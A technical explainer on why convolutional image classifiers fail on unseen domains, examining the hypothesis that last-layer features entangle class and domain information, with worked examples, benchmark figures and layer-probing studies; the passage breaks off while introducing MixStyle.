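# Entangled class and domain features in deep convolutional networks, and whether last-layer features are the problem

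## Convolutional networks, their layers and failure on new domains

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that takes an image as a grid of pixel values and computes a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "guitar". These networks greatly improved image classification during the 2010s, but their accuracy still often falls, sometimes steeply, when images come from a source that was missing from the training data. For example, a network trained on photographs may misclassify sketches of the same animals. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks that were meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

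Researchers disagree about which part of the network causes it to fail on new domains. The entanglement hypothesis is that the last layers mix features of the class with features of the image's source, making the two hard to separate. A rival view is that the last layers' features are adequate and only the final step, which turns them into class scores, weights them badly. A third view is that the last layers discard useful information.

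### From pixels to a class score

ResNet-18 is small enough to follow from end to end. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as the smallest of five networks for ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. ResNet-18 takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel.

The first layer is a convolution with 64 filters. Each filter is a small grid of 147 learned weights, covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each value by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats. The resulting grid of sums is a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, and the layer produces one map per filter. A nonlinear function, ReLU, then sets negative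 values to zero. Without it, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single linear operation. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small window, which shrinks the maps again.

Eight residual blocks follow, in four stages of two. Each block computes

$$y = F(x) + x,$$

where $x$ is the block's input and $F$ is a pair of 3-by-3 convolutions with a ReLU between them. The filters in these blocks read all the feature maps of the layer before, so they can respond to combinations of earlier patterns. He and colleagues added the "$+\,x$" because plain networks got worse with depth: a 34-layer network without it made more errors on ImageNet than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%), while with it the deeper network won (25.0% against 27.9%). The addition also means that a block adjusts what it receives instead of computing a replacement from scratch.

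| Point in ResNet-18 | Feature maps | Size of each | Numbers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 (colours) | 224 × 224 | 150,528 |
| First convolution | 64 | 112 × 112 | 802,816 |
| Stage 1 | 64 | 56 × 56 | 200,704 |
| Stage 2 | 128 | 28 × 28 | 100,352 |
| Stage 3 | 256 | 14 × 14 | 50,176 |
| Stage 4 | 512 | 7 × 7 | 25,088 |
| Average pooling | 512 | 1 × 1 | 512 |

From the first stage to the fourth, each step halves the number of values. Average pooling then reduces it much further by replacing each 7-by-7 map with its mean, which keeps how strongly a pattern occurred but not where. The result is a vector $r$ of 512 values.

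The last operation is linear. For each class $k$, the network has 512 weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and the class score is $w_k \cdot r + b_k$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. To use ResNet-18 on a data set of seven classes, researchers replace the 1,000 sets of weights with seven new sets and train again, usually starting the other layers from their ImageNet values.

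In the usual account, which is based on visualizations of trained filters, early layers detect edges and lines, and deeper layers combine these into textures, shapes and eventually objects (Ballas and Diou, 2023, *Multiscale and Multilayer Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*).

### Three things called the "last layer"

The literature uses "last layer" for three different parts of the network. Kirichenko and colleagues retrain the last layer, by which they mean the linear map from features to class scores. This map takes 512 numbers in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in the larger ResNet-50, which they use in most of their experiments. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, use the term for this map too, but their "last-layer representation" is the vector that enters it, which they also call the penultimate layer. Ballas and Diou locate entanglement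 in the representation that the "final convolutional layers" extract, presumably the stage 4 blocks in ResNet-18.

Three names keep these apart:

- The **final classifier** is the linear map from the vector to the class scores.
- The **last-layer features** are the vector itself.
- The **last convolutional blocks** are the blocks that compute the feature maps from which pooling makes the vector.

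An **intermediate layer** is any layer before the one that produces the last-layer features. A bad final classifier is easy to replace because refitting it leaves the rest of the network unchanged, but bad last-layer features require new training or predicting the image's class from an earlier layer. Papers also count layers differently. He and colleagues count 18 layers with weights, while Uselis and Oh count each residual block as one layer, for a total of eight, excluding the final classifier.

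A linear probe is the standard tool for finding out what a layer contains. The researcher freezes the network, takes the output $r_l(x)$ of layer $l$ for each image $x$, and fits a new linear classifier $W_l r_l(x) + b_l$ to these outputs. High accuracy shows that a linear classifier can predict the class from that layer's output, but not that the network uses this information. The result also depends on the images used to fit the probe, so a probe fitted to the original training data and one fitted to a sample from the new distribution measure different things. Last-layer retraining is the special case in which the probe uses the last-layer features and replaces the final classifier.

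### Domains, shifts and what training rewards

A domain is a source or condition from which images come, such as photographs, sketches or one hospital's scanner. Each domain has its own joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ over images $X$ and labels $Y$. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the data a network is later used on. Images from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and images from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD).

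Ballas and Diou illustrate the two kinds of feature with a cat. Its whiskers are a class feature because they mark the class and stay the same across domains, whether the cat sits on snow or on grass. The grass is a domain-specific feature.

Ordinary training does not distinguish between them. Its name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it looks for the network $f$ with the lowest average loss on the $n$ pooled training examples:

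$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the label, regardless of why the prediction is right. If most cats in the training images sit on grass and most dogs do not, giving weight to grass lowers the loss, just as giving weight to whiskers does. The link between grass and "cat" is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but may not hold in new data.

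Domain generalization means training a model on several domains so that it performs well on a domain absent from training. It is harder than domain adaptation, where the developer has images from the target domain, with or without labels.

Much of the evidence on last-layer features comes from studies of subpopulation shift, which is easily confused with a shift to a new domain. Suppose the training data is a mixture of groups, $p(x,y)=\sum_g \alpha_g\, p_g(x,y)$, where $\alpha_g$ is the share of group $g$. In a subpopulation shift, only the shares change. For example, cats on snow might make up 1% of the training data and half of the test data. A new domain is a component that was never in the mixture. Kirichenko and colleagues make this distinction when they compare their work with research on domain generalization. Their training data typically has examples of every test group, though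 in very unequal numbers, while in domain generalization there is no data from the test domain. A result from one setting may fail in the other, because training on even a few dozen cats on snow gives some pressure to learn a feature that works for them, but there is no such pressure for sketches if the training data contains none. In a borderline case, a group's share in training is exactly zero, but its class and background both appear in other combinations.

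### Test sets with an unseen domain

PACS is the usual starting point. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) built it in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* from 9,991 images in four domains (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch) and seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person). They wanted larger gaps between domains than in the older VLCS, which pools photographs from four existing collections (Caltech, LabelMe, Pascal VOC 2007 and SUN09) in five classes (bird, car, chair, dog and person). The VLCS domains differ mainly in how people chose and framed the pictures.

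The test protocol is leave-one-domain-out. The researcher trains on three domains, tests on the fourth, repeats this until each domain has been held out once, and averages the four accuracies. On PACS, Li and colleagues set aside a tenth of the images from the training domains for choosing settings, so that no image from the held-out domain influenced the model. They found that accuracy was lower than when training and testing within a single domain, by 20.2% on average on PACS and by 10.0% on VLCS.

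Those figures come from AlexNet, an older and weaker network than ResNet-18, so the levels are out of date, but the pattern across domains is still informative. AlexNet, trained on three pooled domains by what amounts to ERM, scored 87.7% on unseen photos, 63.3% on paintings, 63.1% on cartoons and 54.1% on sketches. Photos were a fairly easy test because the network started from ImageNet weights and had already been trained on many photographs. The same caveat applies to any PACS experiment that starts from ImageNet weights, as is common.

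Ballas and Diou test on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and NICO. Office-Home shows everyday objects as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. In NICO, a domain is a context, such as grass or snow around an animal, so the held-out domains show each class in surroundings it did not appear in during training. Uselis and Oh add several variants of ImageNet whose test images differ in style from the training photographs, including silhouettes and images in which texture and shape suggest different classes.

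### Waterbirds and the smallest group

Waterbirds is the best-known test of subpopulation shift. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Each bird is labelled "waterbird" (seabirds and waterfowl) or "landbird" (all others), and each background is water or land. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class are on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

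The four groups contain 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057 images, but papers differ on which size belongs to which group. Kirichenko and colleagues list them in an order that makes the group of 56 landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on land, and the other three sizes follow from that. The 95% rule fits both assignments, since 56 is 5% of 1,113 and 184 is 5% of 3,682, whichever total is the waterbirds. The error in Kirichenko and colleagues probably came from reversing the order of the groups. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper that uses the same data, gives the sizes in the same order and codes landbirds and land backgrounds as 0 and waterbirds and water backgrounds as 1. Matching the sizes to the groups in ascending order of code gives Sagawa's assignment, and matching them in descending order gives Kirichenko's. The error should not affect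 their results, because the two minority groups are the same under either labelling.

| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of a rule that looks only at the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |

A classifier that ignores the bird and labels an image "waterbird" whenever it detects water is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of 4,795 images, or 95.0%. A classifier that failed on every waterbird on land and made no other mistake would reach 98.8%. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the lowest-scoring group, which is zero for both classifiers.

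Real networks come close to the first rule. When Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with ERM for a single pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. After full training, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. By then the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the remaining failure was in generalizing from those 56 images to others like them. These averages weight each group by its share of the training data. Without that weighting, the background rule would score only 50% on the evenly split test images.

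Worst-group accuracy also varies widely with the training recipe. Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9% for ERM on the same data with the same architecture. When they varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and augmentation, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, while average accuracy stayed between 94.4% and 98.1%. An improvement over ERM therefore means little unless the ERM baseline was trained with the same recipe.

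CelebA poses the same problem with natural images. The task is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and the spurious attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM reached 94.8% accuracy on average but only 41.1% on the worst group. MultiCelebA is a variant with more than one spurious attribute, so there are more groups on which a model can fail.

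### Colour and noise

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in artificial colours. Colour correlates with the label in training, but at test time the correlation is absent or different. Uselis and Oh classify this as a conditional shift, meaning that the probability of a label given the image changes. One can also treat each pairing of colour and label as a group, as Kirichenko and colleagues do. Their version has five classes (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on) and five colours, and they can vary the strength of the correlation. With no correlation, a small convolutional network had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%. This fell to 85.1% when 80% of the training digits had their class's colour, to 40.8% at 95%, and to zero at 99.5%. Other papers use other versions, so accuracies on "Colored MNIST" are rarely comparable between papers.

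CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C instead test how well a network handles corrupted images. The network trains on clean images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and is tested on images damaged by noise, blur and similar corruptions. Accuracy can fall simply because the filters respond differently to damaged pixels, even if no background or colour falsely predicted the label in training. An experiment on CIFAR-10-C can therefore show that one layer is more sensitive to corruption than another, but it gives little evidence about whether that layer has mixed features of an object with those of its background, such as a bird and the water behind it.

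## What the entanglement hypothesis claims

Ballas and Diou proposed the entanglement hypothesis in a 2023 preprint, which a journal published in 2024. Their main claim is that "it is challenging to avoid entangled representations" when a classifier relies only on the last layers of a deep convolutional network. An entangled representation, in their sense, contains both class features and domain-specific features irrelevant to the class. They don't say it is impossible to avoid entanglement, and they object only to using the last layers alone. Their own remedy is a network that combines features from many layers, including the last ones.

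The argument has five steps:

1. Deeper layers compose the simple patterns of early layers into complex features.
2. Composition can join class features and domain-specific features in one complex feature.
3. The resulting components are "non-separable".
4. The network then learns to recognize classes by domain-specific shortcuts, and fails where the shortcuts no longer hold.
5. Earlier layers still hold the attributes separately, so a classifier with access to those layers can avoid the problem.

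Ballas and Diou mostly describe these steps as possibilities, writing that composition "may" join the features and that the network "may" learn shortcuts. But they also write that, without remedial measures, the representation will encode any correlation between the training domains and the classes. In a companion paper, *CNNs with Multi-Level Attention for Domain Generalization* (Ballas, 2023), they also attribute the entanglement in networks such as ResNets to correlations in the data.

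The argument depends on the correlation between class and domain, because combining features can either help or hurt generalization across domains. A deep filter that combines whiskers with the shape of an ear is probably a better sign of a cat than either part alone, on grass or on snow. A filter that combines fur with blades of grass is useful only as long as cats and grass occur together. Depth makes both filters possible, and the training data determine which of them lowers the loss.

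A network can also take the shortcut in step 4 without any entanglement. Suppose one of the 512 last-layer features in ResNet-18 responds only to whiskers and another only to grass. If most cats in the training images sit on grass, ERM gives weight to both features, and accuracy falls for cats on snow. Failure on a new domain is not, on its own, evidence that the features are entangled.

### A definition from symmetry

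Ballas and Diou take their formal definition of "disentangled" from *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018). The paper bases its definition on how a representation changes when something in the world changes.

An object on a small grid can move horizontally, move vertically and change colour. If it moves past an edge, it reappears on the opposite side, and the colours also run in a cycle. These changes form a group $G$, a set of transformations that one can chain together and undo. $G$ splits into three smaller groups, $G = G_x \times G_y \times G_c$, because changing the object's horizontal position, vertical position or colour leaves the other two alone. A representation of this world is disentangled if it splits in the same way, into one part that only horizontal moves affect, one that only vertical moves affect and one that only colour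 changes affect.

In symbols, let $W$ be the set of possible states of the world and $Z$ the set of possible representations. The map $f: W \to Z$ covers the whole path from a state to a representation: the state produces an image, and the network turns the image into a vector. Suppose that $G = G_1 \times G_2$ acts on $W$, and write $g \cdot w$ for the state that results when the transformation $g$ acts on the state $w$. The representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets three conditions:

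1. The group also acts on $Z$, so that $g \cdot z$ makes sense for a vector $z$.
2. Changing the world and then computing the representation gives the same result as computing the representation and then changing it: $f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w)$. Mathematicians call this equivariance.
3. $Z$ splits into $Z_1 \times Z_2$, and each part responds only to its own group: $(g_1, g_2)\cdot(z_1, z_2) = (g_1 \cdot z_1,\; g_2 \cdot z_2)$.

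Ballas and Diou apply this to a photograph of a cat on grass. One group of actions changes the cat, and the other changes the grass. In a disentangled representation, replacing the grass with snow alters only $z_2$, and does so by the same rule whatever the animal is. Replacing the cat with a dog alters only $z_1$. A classifier that uses only $z_1$ would then give the same answer whatever ground the animal is on.

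The example stretches the original definition a little, since the transformations Higgins and colleagues have in mind don't change the object's identity. The definition also has limits that matter for photographs. It requires that the two kinds of change not interfere with each other, but rotations in three dimensions do interfere. Turning an object about one axis and then another gives a different result from the reverse order, so no representation can disentangle the rotations into separate axes. Occlusion is another difficulty, because a cat that fills the frame gives the same image on grass as on snow.

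Ballas and Diou's version of the definition differs from the original in two ways. In their equation, elements of the representation act on each other, whereas in Higgins and colleagues' equation, transformations act on elements. This is presumably a slip. More importantly, they leave out equivariance. Without it, nothing connects the action on $Z$ to what happens in the image, so one could choose an action on $Z$ that never changes anything, and every network would satisfy the definition. The rest of this section uses the definition with equivariance restored.

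The definition also requires a representation to keep information that a classifier doesn't need. Higgins and colleagues want the information about every factor kept in its own place, and they distinguish this from an older use of "disentangling", in which a network discards nuisance information. A network whose last layer had discarded all information about the grass would recognize cats just as well as one whose last layer stored it separately.

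### Three senses of "entangled"

A small example shows how much depends on the kind of mixing. Let $y$ be the class, with $+1$ for a cat and $-1$ for a dog, and let $d$ be the domain, with $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for snow. A network could pass any of the following three sets of features to its final classifier:

| Image | $y$ | $d$ | $(y+d,\; y-d)$ | $(yd,\; d)$ | $y+d$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
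| Cat on grass | +1 | +1 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Cat on snow | +1 | −1 | (0, 2) | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| Dog on grass | −1 | +1 | (0, −2) | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| Dog on snow | −1 | −1 | (−2, 0) | (1, −1) | −2 |

**Linearly mixed.** Both numbers in $(y+d,\, y-d)$ depend on the animal and on the ground, but their sum is $2y$, so a linear classifier that weights them equally is always right. These features count as disentangled under the definition of Higgins and colleagues, which does not require the parts of $Z$ to line up with its coordinate axes. Here the animal moves the vector along $(1, 1)$ and the ground moves it along $(1, -1)$. A representation whose individual features respond to both class and domain is therefore not necessarily entangled in the sense that Ballas and Diou cite.

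A network with these features can still fail. Suppose the training data contain only cats on grass and dogs on snow, so that the vectors are $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$. The second number is always zero, so if its weight starts at zero, gradient descent never changes it. The trained score is therefore a multiple of the first number, $y+d$, which is zero for a cat on snow. Only the final classifier is wrong, because the features contain the information needed for the right answer. Refitting the classifier on data that include cats on snow and dogs on grass solves the problem.

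The pair $(yd,\, d)$ also determines the class, since $yd \cdot d = y$, but the classes are **not linearly separable**. Multiplication is not a linear operation, and a linear classifier can be right on at most three of the four images. Any weighted sum of the two numbers has the form $a\,yd + b\,d = d\,(ay + b)$, which changes sign whenever the ground changes. No direction in the space varies with the animal but not with the ground, so these features fail the vector-space version of the definition.

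**Merged with loss of information.** The single number $y+d$ is zero for both a cat on snow and a dog on grass, so no classifier, linear or otherwise, can tell them apart. This representation fails the first two conditions of the definition. Swapping the animal turns a cat on snow (0) into a dog on snow (−2), and a dog on grass (0) into a cat on grass (2). A rule that acts on the representation would have to send 0 to both −2 and 2.

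Researchers can tell the cases apart with probes, as long as they fit the probes to images in which class and domain vary independently. With equal numbers of all four images, the best possible accuracies are:

| Features | Linear classifier, refitted | Nonlinear probe | What a probe of an earlier layer adds, if that layer holds $y$ in linear form |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(y+d,\; y-d)$ | 100% | 100% | Nothing |
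| $(yd,\; d)$ | 75% | 100% | A gain over the linear classifier only |
| $y+d$ alone | 75% | 75% | A gain over both |

Refitting a linear classifier identifies linear mixing, but it reaches 75% accuracy in both of the other cases, so distinguishing them requires a nonlinear probe of the same features. When groups are as unequal in size as those in Waterbirds, a high average accuracy could also hide complete failure on the smallest group.

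Real last-layer features consist of hundreds of numbers, and the results are less clear-cut. A nonlinear probe may score badly because it had too few images to learn from, even though the information is still there. The network computes its last-layer features from the output of earlier layers, so they cannot contain any information about the image that the earlier layers lacked. If a linear probe does better on an earlier layer, the later layers may have destroyed information about the class or only put it into a form that a linear probe cannot read.

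Ballas and Diou do not specify which of these senses they mean. "Non-separable" suggests $(yd,\, d)$ or $y+d$. Under their main hypothesis, however, a representation is entangled if it contains both class and domain information, so even the pair $(y,\, d)$, which keeps the two attributes separate, is entangled. Which sense they mean affects the remedy, because last-layer features that are only linearly mixed need a new final classifier, and using earlier layers does not help.

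### What the separation-rank theorems prove

To support the step from composition to entanglement, Ballas and Diou cite mathematical results on "separation rank", including Cohen and Shashua's *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry* (2016). They write that these results formally show that deep convolutional networks of moderate size can model complex correlations between groups of image regions.

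Cohen and Shashua divide an image into $N$ patches and sort the patches into two sets, $I$ and $J$. The separation rank of a function $h$ of the image is the smallest number $R$ for which

$$h(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \sum_{\nu=1}^{R} g_\nu(x_I)\, g'_\nu(x_J),$$

where each $g_\nu$ depends only on the patches in $I$ and each $g'_\nu$ only on those in $J$. If the rank is 1, the function is a single product and, in their terms, models no interaction between the two sets. The higher the rank, the stronger the dependence that $h$ can express between them.

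The maximum rank depends on how the two sets of patches are arranged in the image. In a deep network that pools over 2-by-2 blocks, it can be very large when every block has patches from both sets. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, with each pixel as a patch and two feature maps in the first layer, Cohen and Shashua's bound guarantees that the maximum is at least $2^{256}$. If the two sets are instead the top and bottom halves of the image, the maximum is no more than the number of channels in the last hidden layer, which was at most 128 in the networks they trained.

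This does not fit the cat on the grass well. An animal and the ground beneath it usually form two large regions rather than interleaved sets of pixels, which is closer to the arrangement in which the network's capacity is low. A shortcut also needs hardly any capacity. If the animal fills the top half and the ground the bottom half, $y+d$ has separation rank 2. The product $yd$ has rank 1 and counts as fully separable, even though it makes the linear classifier fail in the example above. Separation rank concerns patches of an image and does not correspond to any of the three senses in which class and domain can be entangled.

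The theorems also describe what a network can compute, whereas the hypothesis concerns what it learns. Cohen and Shashua partly anticipate this objection by proving that almost every setting of the weights reaches the maximum rank. But this includes the random weights a network has before training, so high rank cannot explain why training on cats on grass leads to failure on cats on snow.

Training may even push the other way. Razin, Maman and Cohen (2022), in *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, study gradient descent in a model equivalent to certain deep convolutional networks. They build on a known result for a simpler model, a product of $L$ matrices. There, each singular value $\sigma$, which gives the strength of one component of the product, changes at the rate

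$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = L\,\sigma^{\,2-2/L}\,\langle -\nabla \mathcal{L},\, C\rangle .$$

The last factor measures how far strengthening the component $C$ would reduce the loss. The factor with $\sigma$ makes weak components grow more slowly than strong ones. With three matrices, a component one tenth as strong as another grows about 21 times more slowly, if both are equally useful. Training that starts near zero therefore builds up a few components one after another and leaves the rest close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that the same effect occurs in the deep model and leads to weak dependence between distant parts of the image. They then added a penalty that counteracts this tendency, which significantly improved ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on tasks that depend on distant regions.

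This is compatible with Cohen and Shashua's result about almost all weights, because a component close to zero still counts towards the exact rank although it hardly affects the output. It also does not refute the hypothesis, because a network with a bias towards nearby regions can still mix fur with the grass right next to it, or the outline of an animal with the style of the drawing.

The networks in the theorems also differ from the ones in use. Cohen and Shashua's proofs cover convolutional arithmetic circuits, which multiply values when pooling and have no ReLU. For ReLU networks, they offer experiments with artificial images of blobs. With and without ReLU, ordinary square pooling worked better for judging whether a blob had holes, and pooling over mirror-image positions worked better for judging its symmetry. But not every theoretical result carries over to ReLU networks. According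 to *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* (2017), the advantage of deep over shallow circuits is "complete", meaning that it holds for all but a negligible set of the functions a deep circuit can compute, while the advantage for ReLU networks is incomplete.

### Whether different layers hold different attributes

The last step of the argument is that earlier layers keep class and domain attributes apart. Ballas and Diou express this by writing the representation as a product of layer outputs,

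$$Z = Z_1 \times \dots \times Z_{L-1},$$

with each $Z_i$ taken from a different intermediate layer. This has the same form as the third condition in the definition of a disentangled representation, but it does not meet that condition. Any list of vectors is a product in this sense. The condition also requires each factor to respond to one kind of change and ignore the others, and layers of a network cannot do that.

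A later layer can respond only to changes in the image that also change the first layer's output. Suppose the first convolution outputs $z_1$ and a later layer outputs $z_2$. The network computes $z_2$ from $z_1$, so $z_2 = \varphi(z_1)$ for some function $\varphi$. If $z_1$ responded only to the grass in a photo of a cat on grass, replacing the cat with a dog would leave $z_1$ unchanged. Then $z_2$ would also be unchanged, so it could not respond to the animal. Real first-layer outputs respond to both the animal and the ground, because both change the pixels.

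In a looser sense, early layers do separate class features from domain features. Their filters cover small windows, so most positions in an early feature map depend on either the cat or the grass, not both. This applies to backgrounds, which occupy their own part of the image, but much less to style. In a sketch, the same pencil strokes depict the whiskers and mark the image as a sketch, so no layer can separate the two by location. Early layers may also be a poor place to look for the class, because a whisker is a composition of edges, while greenness is available from the first convolution onwards. Domain attributes could therefore be easier to read than class attributes in the early layers, but this would need to be measured.

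Ballas and Diou did not measure entanglement in any layer. Their network passes selected layer outputs through additional trained blocks, because the raw outputs would be too large to use directly. If class and domain end up separate, it is because of what these blocks learned. Their evidence is that accuracy on unseen domains improved and that saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on a class score, showed more weight on the object and less on the background than the maps of a network trained by ERM.

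Both findings would also follow if ERM had produced adequate features but a bad final classifier. A classifier that gives too much weight to a clean "grass" feature also produces a saliency map with dark patches of grass. The two kinds of evidence are also inconsistent for sketches. Ballas and Diou's additional training loss failed to improve accuracy on sketches, and they suggested that the dominant white background kept the network from disentangling the important attributes. Yet they present the saliency maps for sketches as showing that the network ignores this background.

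### Disentangling with and without labels

A well-known theorem seems at first to support the view that entanglement is hard to avoid. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) assume that a few independent factors $z_1, \dots, z_n$ generate each image, and that a learning method has access only to the images. They prove that for two or more factors with a joint density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ for which every component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$, and $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$.

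The case of two independent factors with standard normal distributions is easy to check. The mixtures

$$\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

are also independent and standard normal. One can therefore describe the same collection of images as coming from $z_1$ and $z_2$ or from the two mixtures, and no number of images will favour one description over the other. A representation that separates the factors in one description mixes them in the other.

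These mixtures are $(y+d,\, y-d)$ rescaled, and Higgins and colleagues would accept them as disentangled. Locatello and colleagues use a stricter notion, in which a change in one factor should change only one number in the representation. Higgins and colleagues still face the difficulty, because their definition presupposes a division of the world's changes into groups, and they agree that finding the natural division needs more than passive observation. They suggest that an agent could discover it by acting on its surroundings and noting what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that such interaction is necessary.

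The theorem rules out a method that works for any data, but not methods that make correct assumptions. In the example with cats and dogs, each factor is either $+1$ or $-1$, while the sums are −2, 0 or 2, so anyone who knew that the factors were binary could recognize the mixture. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentangling without labels requires assumptions about both the model and the data, but may still be possible in practice.

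Their experiments were nevertheless discouraging. They used six methods and seven data sets to train more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and there appeared to be no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. More disentangled representations also didn't appear to reduce the number of examples needed to learn a later task. This is some evidence against the expectation that disentangling helps by itself, though learning from fewer examples is a different test from classifying images from a new domain.

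The theorem does not apply to image classifiers trained by ERM, because they have labels. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) states that the theorem concerns methods that observe only samples of the images, and that it is a reason to add supervision or built-in assumptions. The theorem does not imply that ordinary training must produce entangled features.

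How much labels help depends on the training data. Suppose that cats and dogs appear equally often on grass and on snow. The labels then identify $y$, because the ground alone does not predict them, but they do not identify $d$. The product $yd$, like $d$, is independent of the class, so a network could store $(y,\, yd)$ instead of $(y,\, d)$ and fit the labels equally well. This makes no difference for classification, since both pairs store $y$ separately.

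If all the cats in training are on grass and all the dogs on snow, the labels fit $d$ as well as they fit $y$, and more images of the same kind do not help. The network needs some cats on snow or dogs on grass, or a design that favours animals over backgrounds. Domain labels would not help here because they would coincide with the class labels, but they can help when the training domains overlap in their classes. Ballas and Diou's method does not use domain labels, so any separation it achieves has to come from the class labels, the variety of the pooled training images, the ImageNet weights it starts from and the design of the network.

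## How much domain information each layer holds, and attempts to remove it

Each block of a convolutional network computes its output from the output of the block before it. If $E$ is the domain of an image and $\Phi^{(i)}$ is the output of block $i$, the data-processing inequality from information theory gives

$$I(\Phi^{(i)};E) \;\ge\; I(\Phi^{(i+1)};E).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about the other. With three equally common domains, a layer can hold at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits about the domain. Each layer can preserve or lose information about the domain but cannot add to it, so the entanglement hypothesis cannot mean that this information builds up towards the last layers.

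Depth can still make the domain easier to decode. Suppose an early layer outputs two numbers $a$ and $b$, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the domain is their product. A linear probe of that layer identifies the domain for at most three of the four combinations. If the next layer computes $ab$, a linear probe of that layer is always right, although the amount of information about the domain is the same. The final classifier is also linear, so it could use the domain in this form, though it may not.

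### Reading the domain from each layer

Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *OOD-Probe*, trained a network on all but one domain, froze it, and then trained linear probes to predict from each layer's output which training domain an image came from. They used ResNet-18 for PACS and VLCS and a four-layer convolutional network for digits, and they list results for 21 training methods, including ERM.

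On PACS and VLCS, the probes' accuracy rose until the middle blocks, then fell. On RotatedMNIST, where each domain contains handwritten digits rotated by a different angle, accuracy fell with depth. These patterns were similar across training methods, and most probes did clearly better than guessing. Since information about the domain cannot increase with depth, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the middle of a ResNet encodes the domain more linearly.

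Overfitting could explain part of the rise. Zhu and colleagues flattened the feature maps, so a probe after the first stage of ResNet-18 receives about 200,000 numbers per image. They trained each probe on 320,000 samples, but PACS has only 9,991 images, so each image appeared at least 32 times. A probe with that many inputs can memorize its training images, which would make the early layers look less informative than they are.

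ColoredMNIST shows a different limitation, which is that domain probes can miss a strong shortcut in the features. The probes barely beat guessing at any layer, presumably because the domains differ only in how often a colour goes with a label, and a single image reveals little about that frequency. Yet colour is the attribute that misleads networks on this data set.

In *DomainDrop*, Guo, Qi and Shi (2023) used a simpler probe on PACS. They averaged each feature map over all positions and fed the averages to a linear domain classifier. The classifiers did fairly well at every layer of ResNet-18, and Guo and colleagues conclude that there are considerable gaps between domains at every depth. The classifier after the first stage receives only 64 averages, so the overall strength of simple patterns must already carry much of the information about the domain.

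Guo and colleagues also computed each channel's average activation in each domain and the standard deviation of these averages across domains. (A channel is one feature map of a layer.)

| Training method | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.43 | 2.06 | 1.54 | 7.84 |
| MixStyle | 4.30 | 2.03 | 1.51 | 7.16 |
| DomainDrop | 3.85 | 1.56 | 1.04 | 5.94 |

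The "blocks" are the four stages of the network. The high value in the last block seems to support the entanglement hypothesis, but the values are not adjusted for activation size, and a stage with larger activations will also show a larger spread. It is therefore safer to compare methods within one column than to compare values between columns.

### Style in the early layers

MixStyle, the method in the second row, rests on the idea that an image's style shows in the mean and standard deviation of its early feature maps. Zhou, Yang and colleagues introduced it in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (2021). For a feature map $x$ from one image and the corresponding map $x'$ from another, they compute

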